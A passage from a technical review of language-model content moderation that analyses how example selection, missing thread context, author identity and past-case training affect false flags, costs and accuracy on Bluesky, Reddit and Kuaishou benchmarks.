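| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 133 | 168 | 280 |
| Highest possible precision | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Highest possible F1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A reviewer checking the flagged posts would see about twelve acceptable posts for each real violation when the model was given the most similar examples, and between five and six when it was given prototypical ones.

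Better recall can't make up for the additional wrong flags. They rise by a factor of 28.7 / 13.6 = 2.1, so precision holds steady only if correct flags rise by the same factor. A model that catches 12 of the 24 violations with prototypical examples would have to catch 25 with the most similar ones, which is impossible.

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, an increase from 13.6 to 28.7 percent would mean roughly 550,000 more wrong flags every day. No sensible operator would deploy the average model of this group, but the estimate illustrates how much the choice of examples can matter.

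"Rude" was the most common wrong label. The ten models gave it to 523 acceptable posts with prototypical examples, 700 with random ones and 1,247 with the most similar ones (counting a post once for each model that mislabeled it). Llama 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 produced a combined 489 of those 1,247.

The number of wrong "rude" flags grew sharply with the most similar examples, but their share of all wrong flags rose only from 40 to 45 percent. Majumdar and colleagues write that the share grew sharply, but the false-positive rates imply that the total also rose, from about 1,310 wrong flags with prototypical examples to 2,770 with the most similar ones. Wrong flags under the other labels combined nearly doubled. Gemma 3, for instance, falsely labelled 30 posts "sexual" with prototypical examples and 176 with the most similar ones. An explanation that covers only insults would therefore leave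 out more than half of the wrong flags.

### Gemini's resistance and its refusals

Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6 percent of random posts, whichever method the researchers used to choose the examples. They counted between 4 and 23 false positives per method, but the count appears in a passage about the "rude" label and may leave out other labels.

A more capable model may be better at ignoring an unhelpful example. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the content of examples while keeping their answers correct, and found that the changed examples could still lower accuracy, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. Their tasks were text-based sentiment classification, logic and mathematics, which are only loosely comparable to moderating posts. Capability also can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 is a frontier model too and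 wrongly flagged four times as many posts as Gemini even with prototypical examples.

When the prompt included examples, Google's interface blocked 11.4 percent of requests on the moderated set before the model produced anything. With written instructions, it blocked at most 0.7 percent. GPT-5.6 refused no requests. Posts labelled "sexual", "porn" or "nudity" made up half of the refusals. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that similar examples may be more explicit and so more likely to set off the filter.

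An operator could send refused posts to human reviewers. That would be reasonable for the moderated set, where most posts are violations, but it might not be for ordinary posts, since an explicit example in the prompt could cause the filter to block a harmless post. The published results don't include a refusal rate for random posts or explain how refusals are scored. If refused posts count as unflagged, the filter could partly explain why Gemini flags few posts.

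### Costs and delays

Examples with images are expensive to process. The table shows what it cost to judge the whole benchmark of about 4,000 posts:

| | Full policy | Random examples | Prototypical examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $158 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $819 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

GPT-5.6 with the most similar examples cost about 64 cents per post, almost exactly what professional reviewers cost per video in the brand-safety test by Levi and colleagues. Those reviewers were far more accurate than any model is here.

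Adding examples also slowed moderation. Gemma 4 needed a little under a second per post with the full policy, about six seconds with prototypical examples and almost 15 with the most similar ones. Qwen3.5 needed 21 seconds with the most similar ones. The three calls account for part of the delay, and differences in caching account for another part. When many prompts begin with the same text and images, a server can process that beginning once and reuse the result. This works for random and prototypical examples, which stay the same from post to post, but the most similar examples change every time and have to be processed again.

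### Ten violations of every kind, whatever the post

Majumdar and colleagues think the most similar examples cause over-flagging because they lead several models to match superficial words or visual details instead of judging whether a post fits the category. This is plausible and consistent with the label copying seen in older models. But they didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why similar examples would cause more of this matching than random ones. What follows is inferred from the study's design and from other experiments.

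The most likely cause of the over-flagging is the quota of ten examples per label. The model sees every post, even a harmless one, alongside the ten most similar threats, the ten most similar rude posts and the ten most similar examples of each other harm. A joke about a cake and a real death threat both get exactly ten threats and ten safe posts, so the mix of labels gives the model no clue about the post. The forced balance of labels in the YouTube experiments had the same effect. The only remaining clue is how closely each example matches the post, which the model has to judge for itself.

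The labels of the nearest examples can help a model a great deal. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified political texts using either the nearest examples overall or the nearest examples within each category. On sentences from party platforms, which have 49 categories, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.55 with the eight nearest examples overall and 0.51 with two from every category, or 98 in all. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the scores were 0.77 and 0.72. (Both prompts included the category definitions.) On the two tasks where the nearest examples overall helped a lot, a simple vote among the neighbours' labels achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement. Most of the benefit was therefore already available from the neighbours' labels, but a quota for each category gives every prompt the same mix of labels.

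But a quota isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, two examples per category still beat definitions alone, which scored 0.40 on the party platforms and 0.55 on the violence reports. The difference on Bluesky may be that almost every post belongs under a single label, "no moderation needed". A quota gives that label ten examples out of a hundred, though it's the right answer for 976 posts out of 1,000.

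A close match with a known violation is also weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Singh and colleagues point out that general-purpose embeddings reflect all of a post's topics and visual features together, not harm in particular. As a rough indication of the effect, posts in the near-moderated set, which were close to a known violation, were about 13 times as likely to be unsafe as random posts, but about two in three were still fine.

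Prototypical examples probably cause less over-flagging because they resemble the post less. The model can easily tell a typical insult aimed at a politician from a joke about a burnt cake. A sneer about somebody's baking is harder to distinguish from the joke because it shares the subject, the picture and perhaps half the words. The difference is that the sneer has a target, and the model has to make this distinction for each of the ten "rude" examples and then again for each of the other labels.

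### Ninety against ten

A higher share of unsafe examples could make a model flag more posts even if the content of the examples had no effect. *BiasICL* (2025) varied the share of positive examples in prompts about skin cancer and chest X-rays while keeping the total number fixed. As that share rose, the multimodal models gave the positive answer more often, mostly in a near-linear way.

To see how strong this effect could get, suppose a model took the mix of labels in its prompt as the base rate. The odds that a post is a violation are

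odds after reading = odds before reading × (how typical the post is of violations / how typical it is of acceptable posts)

In the real stream, the odds that a post is a violation, before reading it, are 24 to 976, or about 1 to 41. A post should therefore be flagged only if its content is at least 41 times as typical of violations as of acceptable posts. With 90 unsafe examples and 10 safe ones, those odds become 9 to 1, and the model would flag every post unless its content is at least nine times as typical of acceptable posts as of violations. It would very likely flag the cake post, which contains "crime" and "lock up".

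No model in the test went that far, and the count can't be the main reason the most similar examples did worse, because prototypical and random prompts also contain 90 unsafe and 10 safe examples. The count also doesn't explain the differences between models. In the three calls that the open models received, unsafe examples outnumbered safe ones by only two, three or four to one. Gemini's examples weren't split this way, so it presumably received all 90 unsafe and 10 safe examples together, yet it flagged the least.

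### Safe examples from official accounts

Another weakness of the safe examples is that they all come from official accounts. A model comparing the two groups of examples could conclude that formal posts are safe and informal ones are violations, a rule that would work badly on a social network.

All three methods drew on the same pool of safe posts, so this too is mainly a reason for over-flagging in general. But it may interact with similarity. When the unsafe examples share the cake post's subject, tone is one of the few obvious differences left between them and the safe examples, and the cake post's tone is closer to that of the unsafe ones.

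There is some evidence that the source of the safe examples isn't the main problem for every model. When Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama 4 on the safe set, which comes from the same official accounts, it flagged 2.0 percent of the posts with the Bluesky policy and 30.9 percent with the most similar examples. Here the safe examples suited the posts as well as they possibly could. Llama 4 still flagged almost a third of what universities, newsrooms and charities had posted, apparently because the nearest violations outweighed them. (The thinking version of Qwen3-VL did something similar with random examples, flagging 22.3 percent of the safe set.)

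### Examples that reviewers would overturn

Some of the examples have labels that other people disagree with. Annotators judged about 16 percent of the posts in the moderated set acceptable, and the examples come from the same stream of Bluesky labels, which nobody checked a second time. If the examples have the same error rate, those annotators would judge about 15 of the 90 violations in a prompt acceptable.

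The errors are more common in some categories than others. Singh and colleagues rejected a third of the "intolerant" labels they checked and about half of the "rude" ones. In the call that covers hostility, the annotators would therefore reject about three of the ten "intolerant" examples, five of the ten "rude" ones and one of the ten threats. A model that learns from those ten "rude" posts learns a very low threshold for rudeness.

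Missing threads explain part of the disagreement. The annotators upheld 91 percent of all labels on posts that start a thread and 72 percent of those on replies, often noting that they needed to see more. The model also sees the examples without their threads. If somebody wrote that their bakery had burnt down and a stranger answered, "At least something finally got cooked in there," Bluesky's moderators would have good reason to label the reply "rude". In the prompt, the same reply is a mild joke about an oven labelled "rude", and it would be among the nearest neighbours of the cake post.

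Labels like this can change a model's verdicts. Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts fixed but swapped two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", and the models' answers moved towards the substituted labels. Written definitions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Choosing the most similar examples may also retrieve more mislabeled posts, which would help explain the gap between the methods. The posts labeled rude that are closest to a harmless post are likely to be among the mildest, and annotators are most likely to reject the label on those. Prototypical examples, which are near the average of their label, are probably clearer cases. Nobody has checked this, but it would be easy to have annotators judge the examples retrieved for a few hundred ordinary posts and compare them with the prototypical ones.

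Whether a flag is wrong also depends on whose judgment is used as the reference. On the moderated set, Gemma 4 flagged 27 posts with prototypical examples that it passed with the full policy. Annotators agreed with the policy version on 22 of them, including "Performative horseshit" and "You're going to hell". But the annotators worked from written rules similar to the policy, and Bluesky had labelled every post in this set, so flagging those 22 was closer to its actual moderation. An operator who wants to reproduce past moderation decisions might prefer the examples.

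That argument is much weaker for ordinary posts. Bluesky had flagged only three of the 988 random posts. But moderators never looked at most of the others, so nobody knows how many of the 1,247 false "rude" labels they would have agreed with.

### Three calls and no detailed rules

The results for open-weight models don't allow a clean comparison between examples and policy, because the two setups also differed in other ways. The setup with examples included the label descriptions but left out the detailed rules, which made exceptions for exaggeration and dark humour and had roughly halved flagging on random posts. It also used three verdicts, any of which could flag the post, while the policy prompt asked for only one.

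Three chances to go wrong add up. If each call wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable posts and the errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

or about 14 percent. A model with a tolerable error rate in each call would end up near the 13.6 percent that the researchers measured with prototypical examples. So when Qwen3.5 goes from flagging 3.4 percent of posts with the policy to 21.8 percent with prototypical examples, the examples themselves may deserve only a small part of the blame. The commercial models give a better comparison because they didn't need the three calls, but they too lost the detailed rules.

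None of this explains the gap between prototypical and most similar examples. For a given model, the two conditions differed only in how the examples were selected. Both used the same number of calls, the same short descriptions, the same number of examples per label and the same pool of safe posts.

The three calls do make the gap look wider. If all ten models had used three calls, the pooled rates of 13.6 and 28.7 percent would correspond to 4.8 and 10.7 percent per call, so a difference of 6 points per call becomes 15 points overall. But the most similar examples slightly more than double the errors whether they are measured per call or overall.

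Gemini's costs rose so steeply that Majumdar and colleagues suspect the most similar examples also included more images. Longer prompts with more images might confuse weaker models whatever the images show, and this test can't separate that effect from the effect of similarity.

### What a fairer test would change

The most useful change would be to drop the quota and retrieve the nearest past decisions regardless of label. Mazzoni and Failla did this on a text version of ModerationBench, and both of their models became better at separating unsafe posts from safe ones. The result may not hold on an ordinary stream, because their version was 30 percent unsafe and, on their other benchmarks, one of the two models often just flagged more or fewer posts without separating them better.

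Retrieval without a quota needs a store that includes ordinary acceptable posts. Random unlabelled posts would be a decent source, since only 21 of the 994 posts in the benchmark's random set, about 2 percent, were unsafe. But for a borderline post, retrieval would tend to return the unlabelled posts that resemble violations, and more than a third of the posts in the near-moderated set were unsafe. People would have to check the stored posts that resemble violations.

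Majumdar and colleagues could also hold the rules constant by including the full policy in every prompt. At 3,014 words, the policy is short compared with a hundred posts with images, and using five or ten examples instead of a hundred would leave plenty of room for it. The open models could then answer in a single call, or the policy-only prompt could also use three calls. The policy might not help much once the prompt includes examples. When Mishra and colleagues added definitions to the nearest examples, most scores stayed level or fell slightly. Bluesky's detailed rules are more likely to help than ordinary definitions because many of them are exceptions, which examples of violations can't show.

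Classifying each post by a vote of its retrieved examples' labels would show whether the model adds anything beyond those labels. Varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, with the selection method fixed, would measure the effect of that ratio. When an example or the post under review is a reply, the prompt should include the post it answers. ModerationBench records both Bluesky's label and the annotators' verdict for each post, so a new test could score every model against both and measure how often apparent errors match Bluesky's label.

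Removing the quota is also risky, because most posts would then be shown with only acceptable examples. The model might pass a real threat because every example is labelled "no moderation needed". *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that accuracy in small models fell to 12 percent or less when all the examples shared one label. A fairer test would therefore need many more than 24 violations, including some unlike anything in the store.

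## Harm that depends on facts outside the post

The models in the Bluesky experiments judged each reply without the post it answered. A model can misjudge such a reply for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the deciding detail is in the post but the embedding gives it little weight, so retrieval returns misleading examples, though a careful reader could still judge the post correctly. In other cases the post lacks the detail, such as who is speaking, to whom, in reply to what, or after which event. Neither a policy prompt nor demonstrations can supply it, because the rules are the same for every post and the demonstrations are about other posts.

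Suppose the photo of the burnt cake includes a small card with the baker's full name. The embedding would hardly change, and retrieval would return the same kitchen jokes, but "Lock up whoever baked it" would now refer to a named person. A model that reads the card can take this into account. Without the card, the picture and caption don't show whether the user is joking about their own baking or has posted the photo under a local baker's announcement that her shop is closing.

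### Details that are there to see

Benign confounders mislead systems that overlook a changed caption or picture, even though the change is visible in the post. Ordinary posts can mislead a similarity measure in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues built a near-moderated set from posts resembling known violations. Flagging every post in that set for its resemblance would be correct for about 35 percent of them. Gemini 3.5, given the same posts and the full policy, was correct for about 88 percent, as estimated from its precision and recall. The annotators also judged these posts from their text and images, so by their standard most of the deciding details were in the posts.

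Bluesky's own moderation service makes errors of this kind with images. Singh and colleagues looked at 50 posts that the service had labelled but the annotators had judged safe. These included body art that resembled self-harm, film stills labelled as graphic, and pop album covers with no sexual intent. The service applies the self-harm label whenever its image classifier gives a self-harm score of 0.96 or more. This rule depends on appearance, so painted wounds can trigger it. Appearance is usually a good guide, but it fails regularly. The annotators upheld 92 percent of the self-harm labels they checked, 86 percent of the "sexual" ones and 80 percent of the "graphic-media" ones.

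Recognising a still from a film takes knowledge that isn't in the picture, but that knowledge applies to every copy of the still, so a multimodal model can learn it in training. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to write background about the people and things a post names, then adds that text to a classifier's input. This could help with a reference to a film or a politician, but it can't show whose announcement the cake post was answering.

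### Why accuracy stops at 70 percent

No method that sees only the post, including a neighbour vote, can tell identical posts apart. Suppose a campaign against the baker spreads until 70 of every 100 copies of the cake post are harassment and 30 are jokes. A method that flags every copy gets 70 right, compared with 30 for one that passes them all. Flagging a random 70 percent would be worse than flagging them all, with an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

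For a whole stream of posts, the limit is

best accuracy = Σ P(x) × max( r(x), 1 − r(x) )

where x is everything the method sees, P(x) is the share of posts that look like x, and r(x) is the share of violations among them. If posts like the cake post made up a tenth of the stream and the method judged all the others perfectly, its accuracy could reach 97 percent, so the limit can be severe for one kind of post and barely show in the total.

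The formula also gives the value of a missing fact. Suppose the method can see whether a copy is a reply to the baker:

| What the method sees | Copies | Harassment | Best verdict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 100 | 70 | flag | 70 |
| A reply to the baker | 65 | 62 | flag | 62 |
| Not a reply to the baker | 35 | 8 | pass | 27 |

With the thread, the method can get 89 cases right (62 + 27). The other 11 depend on facts outside the thread, such as whether the author is the baker's sister.

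Retrieving recently labelled copies can help by showing the model that most are now harassment, but it can't show which ones are jokes. A model trained before the campaign would presumably take every copy for a joke and get only 30 right. If it instead repeated the label of one randomly retrieved copy, its expected accuracy would be 58 percent. A majority vote of five would reach 63 percent, and larger votes would approach 70.

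A test may not show the limit. Reviewers who see only the post will probably label all 100 copies the same way. A model that agrees with them then scores 100 percent while misjudging 30 of the copies.

### Telling the model who is speaking

The author's identity can change the verdict on a post because members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that outsiders use against them. Thomas Davidson tested whether multimodal models take this into account. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (2024) studies GPT-4o. The journal version, *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), covers more models and compares them with 1,854 human participants.

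Both versions use conjoint experiments, in which judges see many invented cases whose attributes vary independently. Davidson created simulated social media posts, varied the slurs, the users' demographics and other attributes, and gave the models a hate speech policy to apply. The code repository, *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, contains templates and a set of faces for turning the posts into images. It also has folders for versions without faces and versions without names, so researchers can separate visual from written signs of identity.

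Because the attributes vary independently, the average effect of one of them is a simple difference:

effect = flagging rate with the attribute − flagging rate without it

The experiment has to measure how the effect of the author's identity changes with the wording, because the average effect doesn't show whether a model is using context or is biased. A model might flag a reclaimed slur in 20 percent of posts by Black authors and 70 percent of posts by white authors, but flag an ordinary insult in 40 percent of posts by either group. That model uses race only where it changes what the word means. If it also flagged the ordinary insult more often for one group, it would be biased.

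GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs, and it used context much as human annotators did. Its judgments varied less with context when identity was signaled only visually or only in writing. In the journal version, the larger and more advanced models came close to the human participants' judgments. Demographic biases and lexical biases (reactions to particular words) remained widespread, and both were worse in smaller models.

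Davidson also found that prompting could strengthen the models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it, and that some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of identity. Telling a model to disregard the author's face may therefore not be enough, and an operator who wants a verdict unaffected by it would do better to leave the profile picture out of the input.

These experiments are good evidence that a capable model can use a missing fact when someone supplies it, but weaker evidence about moderation on a real platform, where many profiles show a cartoon or a dog and give no indication of race. Agreement with human participants is also a limited standard, because the participants may share some of the models' biases.

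### Reclaimed slurs without an author

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on the text of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, without author profiles. At least five members of the relevant communities had judged each post after being asked to suppose that its author belonged to the group. The systems agreed very little with the majority verdict (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that baseline, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

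Much of the failure seems to come from overlooked details in the posts that are plain mainly to readers who know how the community talks. The prompts, as Chance and Chang describe them, don't tell the systems to assume that the author is a member of the group, and a system that treats the author as a hostile stranger will lean towards "derogatory". But the annotators assumed group membership for all 300 posts, so that assumption can't explain why they called one post reclaimed and another derogatory. They must have found that difference in the text.

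Adding definitions to the prompt raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and lowered it for two, Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. With definitions, the models repeated words such as "camaraderie" and "pride" and dropped most of the vocabulary they had previously used for each slur.

ShieldGemma, Google's safety model, improved the most on the pooled posts after Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to lower scores overall and see no better separation between the two uses. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests separation may have improved slightly, but the model also became more likely to miss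 real abuse.

All the systems agreed least with the annotators on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative. An operator relying on them would be most likely to misjudge Black users, and adding a definition would not reliably prevent this.

### How much do missing threads matter?

A comment's thread is easier to supply than a person's identity because the platform already stores it. But most systems for detecting hate speech and toxicity judge comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

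In the Bluesky audit, the annotators, who saw no threads, rejected more of the labels on replies than of those on posts that start a thread. Most of this gap comes from the mix of labels rather than the missing context. The disputed labels "rude" and "intolerant" are mostly on replies, while "porn" and "nudity", which are easy to confirm, are mostly on posts that start a thread.

Singh and colleagues' table of results by label makes it possible to correct for this, except for "rude", because only three of the rude posts in the sample started a thread. Across the other eight labels, the annotators upheld 80 percent of the labels on replies. If they had upheld each label as often on replies as on posts that start a thread, the figure would have been 77 percent. They upheld labels for threats more often on replies (91 percent) than on other posts (81 percent), but upheld the "sexual" label less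 often on replies (69 percent) than on other posts (88 percent). Some of these groups are small, with only 16 threats that weren't replies.

The gap between replies and other posts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of missing threads. The notes in which annotators asked for more context are better evidence. A proper test would have the same people, or the same model, judge the same replies with and without the thread.

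### Showing a model the comment being answered

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran such a test on language models. Their main dataset was 1.25 million text comments from news sites, and the models labelled each reply with and without the comment it answered.

One study found that the models mistake direct address for an attack. Claude Haiku 5.5 called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its verdict when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that crowd raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent of the same two groups. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with depth, although the raters' labels show it falling slightly.

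Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased its error, although that context should help distinguish a "you" that introduces an insult from one that introduces a friendly suggestion. Haiku overstated the change in toxicity by 1.29 percentage points per level of depth when it saw replies alone and by 1.59 when it also saw the comment being answered.

The crowd raters had seen each comment alone, however, so a model that used the thread correctly could still disagree with their labels. A different group of raters relabelled some of the replies with the earlier comment in view, which avoids this problem. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply was to be judged toxic when it answered a toxic comment than when it answered a non-toxic one. For people, this ratio rose from 2.48 without the earlier comment to 3.36 with it. For all seven models, it fell when they saw the earlier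 comment. This suggests that operators can't count on context alone to bring a model closer to human judgment.

### The same meme in another community

The meaning of a meme can depend as much on the community as on the thread. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a meme about the difference between a stack and a heap, which programmers recognise as two ways of storing data and other people see as two kinds of pile. The researchers collected 1,565 memes from five Reddit communities, together with the text of each post and, where available, its top comment. They asked ten models, without examples, how the text related to the meme, what the comment meant and what the poster intended. They did not ask the models to judge harm, so the results apply to moderation only indirectly.

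Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, correctly identified the relationship between text and meme in 86 percent of posts from the general forum r/meme and 72 percent from r/ProgrammerHumor. Ignoring the surrounding text or comments accounted for 42 percent of errors among ordinary multimodal models and 23 percent among those that reason before answering. Models therefore don't always use the context they are given, though reasoning seems to help.

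One test replaced a post's text with random text from elsewhere, which is the closest any test came to moving a meme into another thread. On the task of explaining how the parts of a post connect, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell by 12 percent without any text, 8 percent with random text, and 34 percent without the image. It's odd that random text was better than none, and some of the apparent benefit of context may come from giving the model more to write about, whatever the context contains.

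Comments can also mislead a model. Gemini scored 76.1 on inferring the poster's intention when the top comment sincerely disagreed with the post, but 52.0 when the disagreement was sarcastic. If somebody answered the cake post with "Yes, life sentence, no parole", a model could take the reply as support for a real threat.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContextAware*, tested harm detection on images that users had posted as comments under 871 videos about interracial couples on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Their system has GPT-4o read the video's title, its hashtags, the 20 most-liked comments and five random ones. It then judges the most-liked images and uses those judgments as examples for judging the rest. Wei and colleagues report better accuracy and F1 than earlier methods.

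That overall gain combines the effects of the thread and the cases. The design also makes it hard to see whether context changes the verdict on a particular image, because the system handles near-identical images as a group and the researchers removed duplicates when they labelled the data. If a picture of a monkey is harmless under a zoo video and racist under a wedding video, a system has to judge the two copies separately to get both right.

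### Unequal treatment, privacy and what reviewers know

If a model is given the author's identity, two people can post the same words and get different verdicts because of who they appear to be. For a reclaimed slur, this may match the norms of the community concerned. But the demographic biases that Davidson found could carry over to other decisions, and a user whose post is removed will find it hard to learn whether race played a part. Faces and names also don't always show a person's race, so a model that relies on them would misjudge a Black user with a cartoon avatar. It would also be easy to abuse, because anybody can borrow a profile picture before posting a slur.

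Using race, religion or sexuality in moderation also raises considerable privacy problems. A platform has to ask for this information or guess it, and then handle it for millions of people who never broke a rule. Researchers avoid much of this by removing personal details. Zhao and colleagues anonymised all usernames, and Wei and colleagues deleted mentions of other users from the comments. This protects people, but it also removes some of the information about who is speaking to whom, so the resulting data can't be used to measure how much that information would help.

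Using the thread avoids some of these problems, because the comment being answered is usually already public and using it requires no guess about anyone's race. It would make sense for an operator to try the thread before identity, though the results with Haiku show that the operator would have to test whether it improves the verdicts.

Human reviewers often lack the same facts. The Bluesky annotators and the original crowd raters of the news comments judged replies without seeing what those replies were responding to, and the 70 percent limit applies to people as well as models. A comparison between models and people therefore shouldn't fault a model for missing something no reviewer could have known, but a user whose joke is flagged by mistake is harmed whether a model or a person flagged it. A reviewer can also open the thread if the software allows it, and Singh and colleagues think Bluesky's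 moderators may have had context that the annotators didn't.

When the deciding fact can't be found out, the operator still has to choose which error to accept. If 70 of 100 identical posts are violations, flagging them all does less harm than passing them all as long as a wrong flag is less than 70 / 30 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation. How bad a wrong flag is depends on what the flag does. By default, Bluesky covers posts labelled "intolerant" with a warning that users can click through, and hides posts labelled "threat" or "rude" from their feeds. If the other 30 posts are jokes, putting a warning on them is much easier to justify than removing them.

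The operator could also send only the doubtful posts to a reviewer who can see the thread, and might identify them by how long the model reasons. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared people with three frontier models on pairs of posts. The models reasoned longer on the pairs that people took longer to decide, and both people and models made more effort when the posts didn't differ in the attributes that mattered most. This may not hold for a single post with a missing fact, since a model might just as easily take the cake post for an obvious joke and answer at once.

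## Moderating from past cases at Kuaishou and Meta

A reviewer's verdict on a doubtful post can guide decisions on later ones. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and Meta have both built moderation systems that use past verdicts. Kuaishou trains its model on these verdicts, so correcting the system requires more training. Meta stores them in a library that the model consults, so an operator can correct the system by editing the library.

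### Codes and precedents

Researchers often compare written policies to civil law and past moderation decisions to common law. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, lower courts must follow the decisions of higher ones. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany rely on written codes, but *PriCL* (2015), a paper on privacy case law, notes that civil-law judges often treat earlier decisions as persuasive, though they aren't required to.

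The comparison fits best where written rules have gaps or go out of date. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), on how platforms handle user reports, points out that moderators struggle to keep detailed policies current as norms change, and suggests using their past decisions as precedents.

Retrieved examples differ most from legal precedents in what they contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a common-law judgment: the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. A retrieved post with its label supplies only the facts and the result. Courts need the other three parts to "distinguish" a case, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. Without them, a moderator has to guess which differences between two posts are relevant.

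Similarity also works differently in law, where it depends on the issue. In the encyclopedia's example, knives are analogous to guns if the issue is weapons, and to teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. An encoder usually gives two posts one similarity score, whatever the issue is.

A precedent also binds later courts, sometimes even when it was wrong, while a model can disregard a demonstration. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether this difference matters, using text comments from three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings from two groups of people. For each comment, human participants saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which ones applied, and the marked cases determined the verdict. In four of the five groups, these verdicts matched the group's own decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often than verdicts based on written guidelines. When language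 models replaced the participants, the gain was 21 to 33 points in the same four groups.

After reading the cases, the participants also gave their own verdicts, which didn't have to follow the cases. In those four groups, these verdicts were not significantly better than judging from the guidelines. (In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they were better by 20 points.) So most of the benefit came from making the cases binding, which an ordinary prompt with demonstrations doesn't do. Chen and Zhang didn't test the non-binding version with language models, because the cases wouldn't all fit in the prompt.

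### KuaiMod's thousand videos

Kuaishou published its system, KuaiMod, in April 2025. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a common-law system, in contrast to Kuaishou's manual guidelines, which are meant to define every violation.

They tested it on 1,000 videos, 422 of them harmful, in 15 categories of violation. The harmful ones came from three daily lists:

- the most reported videos, each with more than 30 reports
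- the most disliked videos, each with a dislike rate above 50 percent
- videos with more than 2,000 plays and more than 80 percent negative comments

The harmless videos came from a list that reviewers had picked for quality. Nobody had reported them, and their dislike rate was below 0.1 percent. Thirty annotators then judged the candidates, and the researchers kept only videos with consistent labels. The test therefore leaves out most borderline videos, such as a rude joke that many viewers enjoyed but a few reported.

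### Putting cases into the weights

For training, the researchers labelled a larger set from the same sources, 24,562 videos in all, and turned the verdicts into written rationales:

1. A large Kuaishou model, YuanQi-20B, receives a video with its category and explains why the category applies.
2. The same model rewrites the explanation as a review in five steps. It describes the video, looks for violations in the picture and text, checks whether it can already decide, consults user comments if it can't, and gives a category with reasons.
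3. The model checks its own output, and people correct the faulty reviews.

A smaller model, YuanQi-7B, learns to reproduce these reviews. It then judges the training videos several times, and the researchers pair its correct reviews with its incorrect ones. Training on the pairs reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(r)/π₀(r)) − log(π(w)/π₀(w)) ] )

where r is the right review, w the wrong one, π(r) the probability that the model gives r, and π₀(r) the probability it gave r before this stage. The function σ is the one from the neighbour vote, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The loss falls as the right review gains probability relative to the wrong one. After this, KuaiMod judges new videos with no past cases in its prompt.

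This makes "common law" a loose description. KuaiMod can't show which past case a decision follows, and nobody can overrule a single case by deleting it. Its list of categories has also grown from 15 to more than 100, which looks rather like a legal code.

### Fewer wrong flags, about as many catches

The published rates give these counts for the benchmark:

| | Harmful videos caught (of 422) | Harmless videos wrongly flagged (of 578) | Accuracy |
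|---|---|---|---|
| YuanQi-7B, untrained | 213 | 264 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no question | 338 | 154 | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o, list of categories | 351 | 199 | 73.0% |
| KuaiMod | 357 | 11 | 92.4% |

(For GPT-4o's yes-or-no run, the published table swaps the harmful and harmless columns. Only the reverse reading gives the stated accuracy.)

Before training, KuaiMod's base model scored below the 57.8 percent that a program would get by passing every video. The trained KuaiMod beat GPT-4o almost entirely because it wrongly flagged fewer harmless videos; it caught only 6 to 19 more harmful ones. At the Bluesky base rate of 24 violations in 1,000, the same error rates would give KuaiMod a precision of about 0.52 and GPT-4o, with the yes-or-no question, about 0.07. But ordinary harmless videos are harder to judge than the hand-picked ones in this test. KuaiMod had also trained on thousands of other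 videos from the same high-quality list, so it may partly have learned to recognise videos from that list.

The rationales seem to matter, as reasons did in the Mastodon experiment. Accuracy fell to 86.7 percent without the explanations from step 1 and to 86.6 percent without the five-step format. Another open model, Intern-VL-7B, scored 77.5 percent after training on category labels alone and 89.8 percent with KuaiMod's full method.

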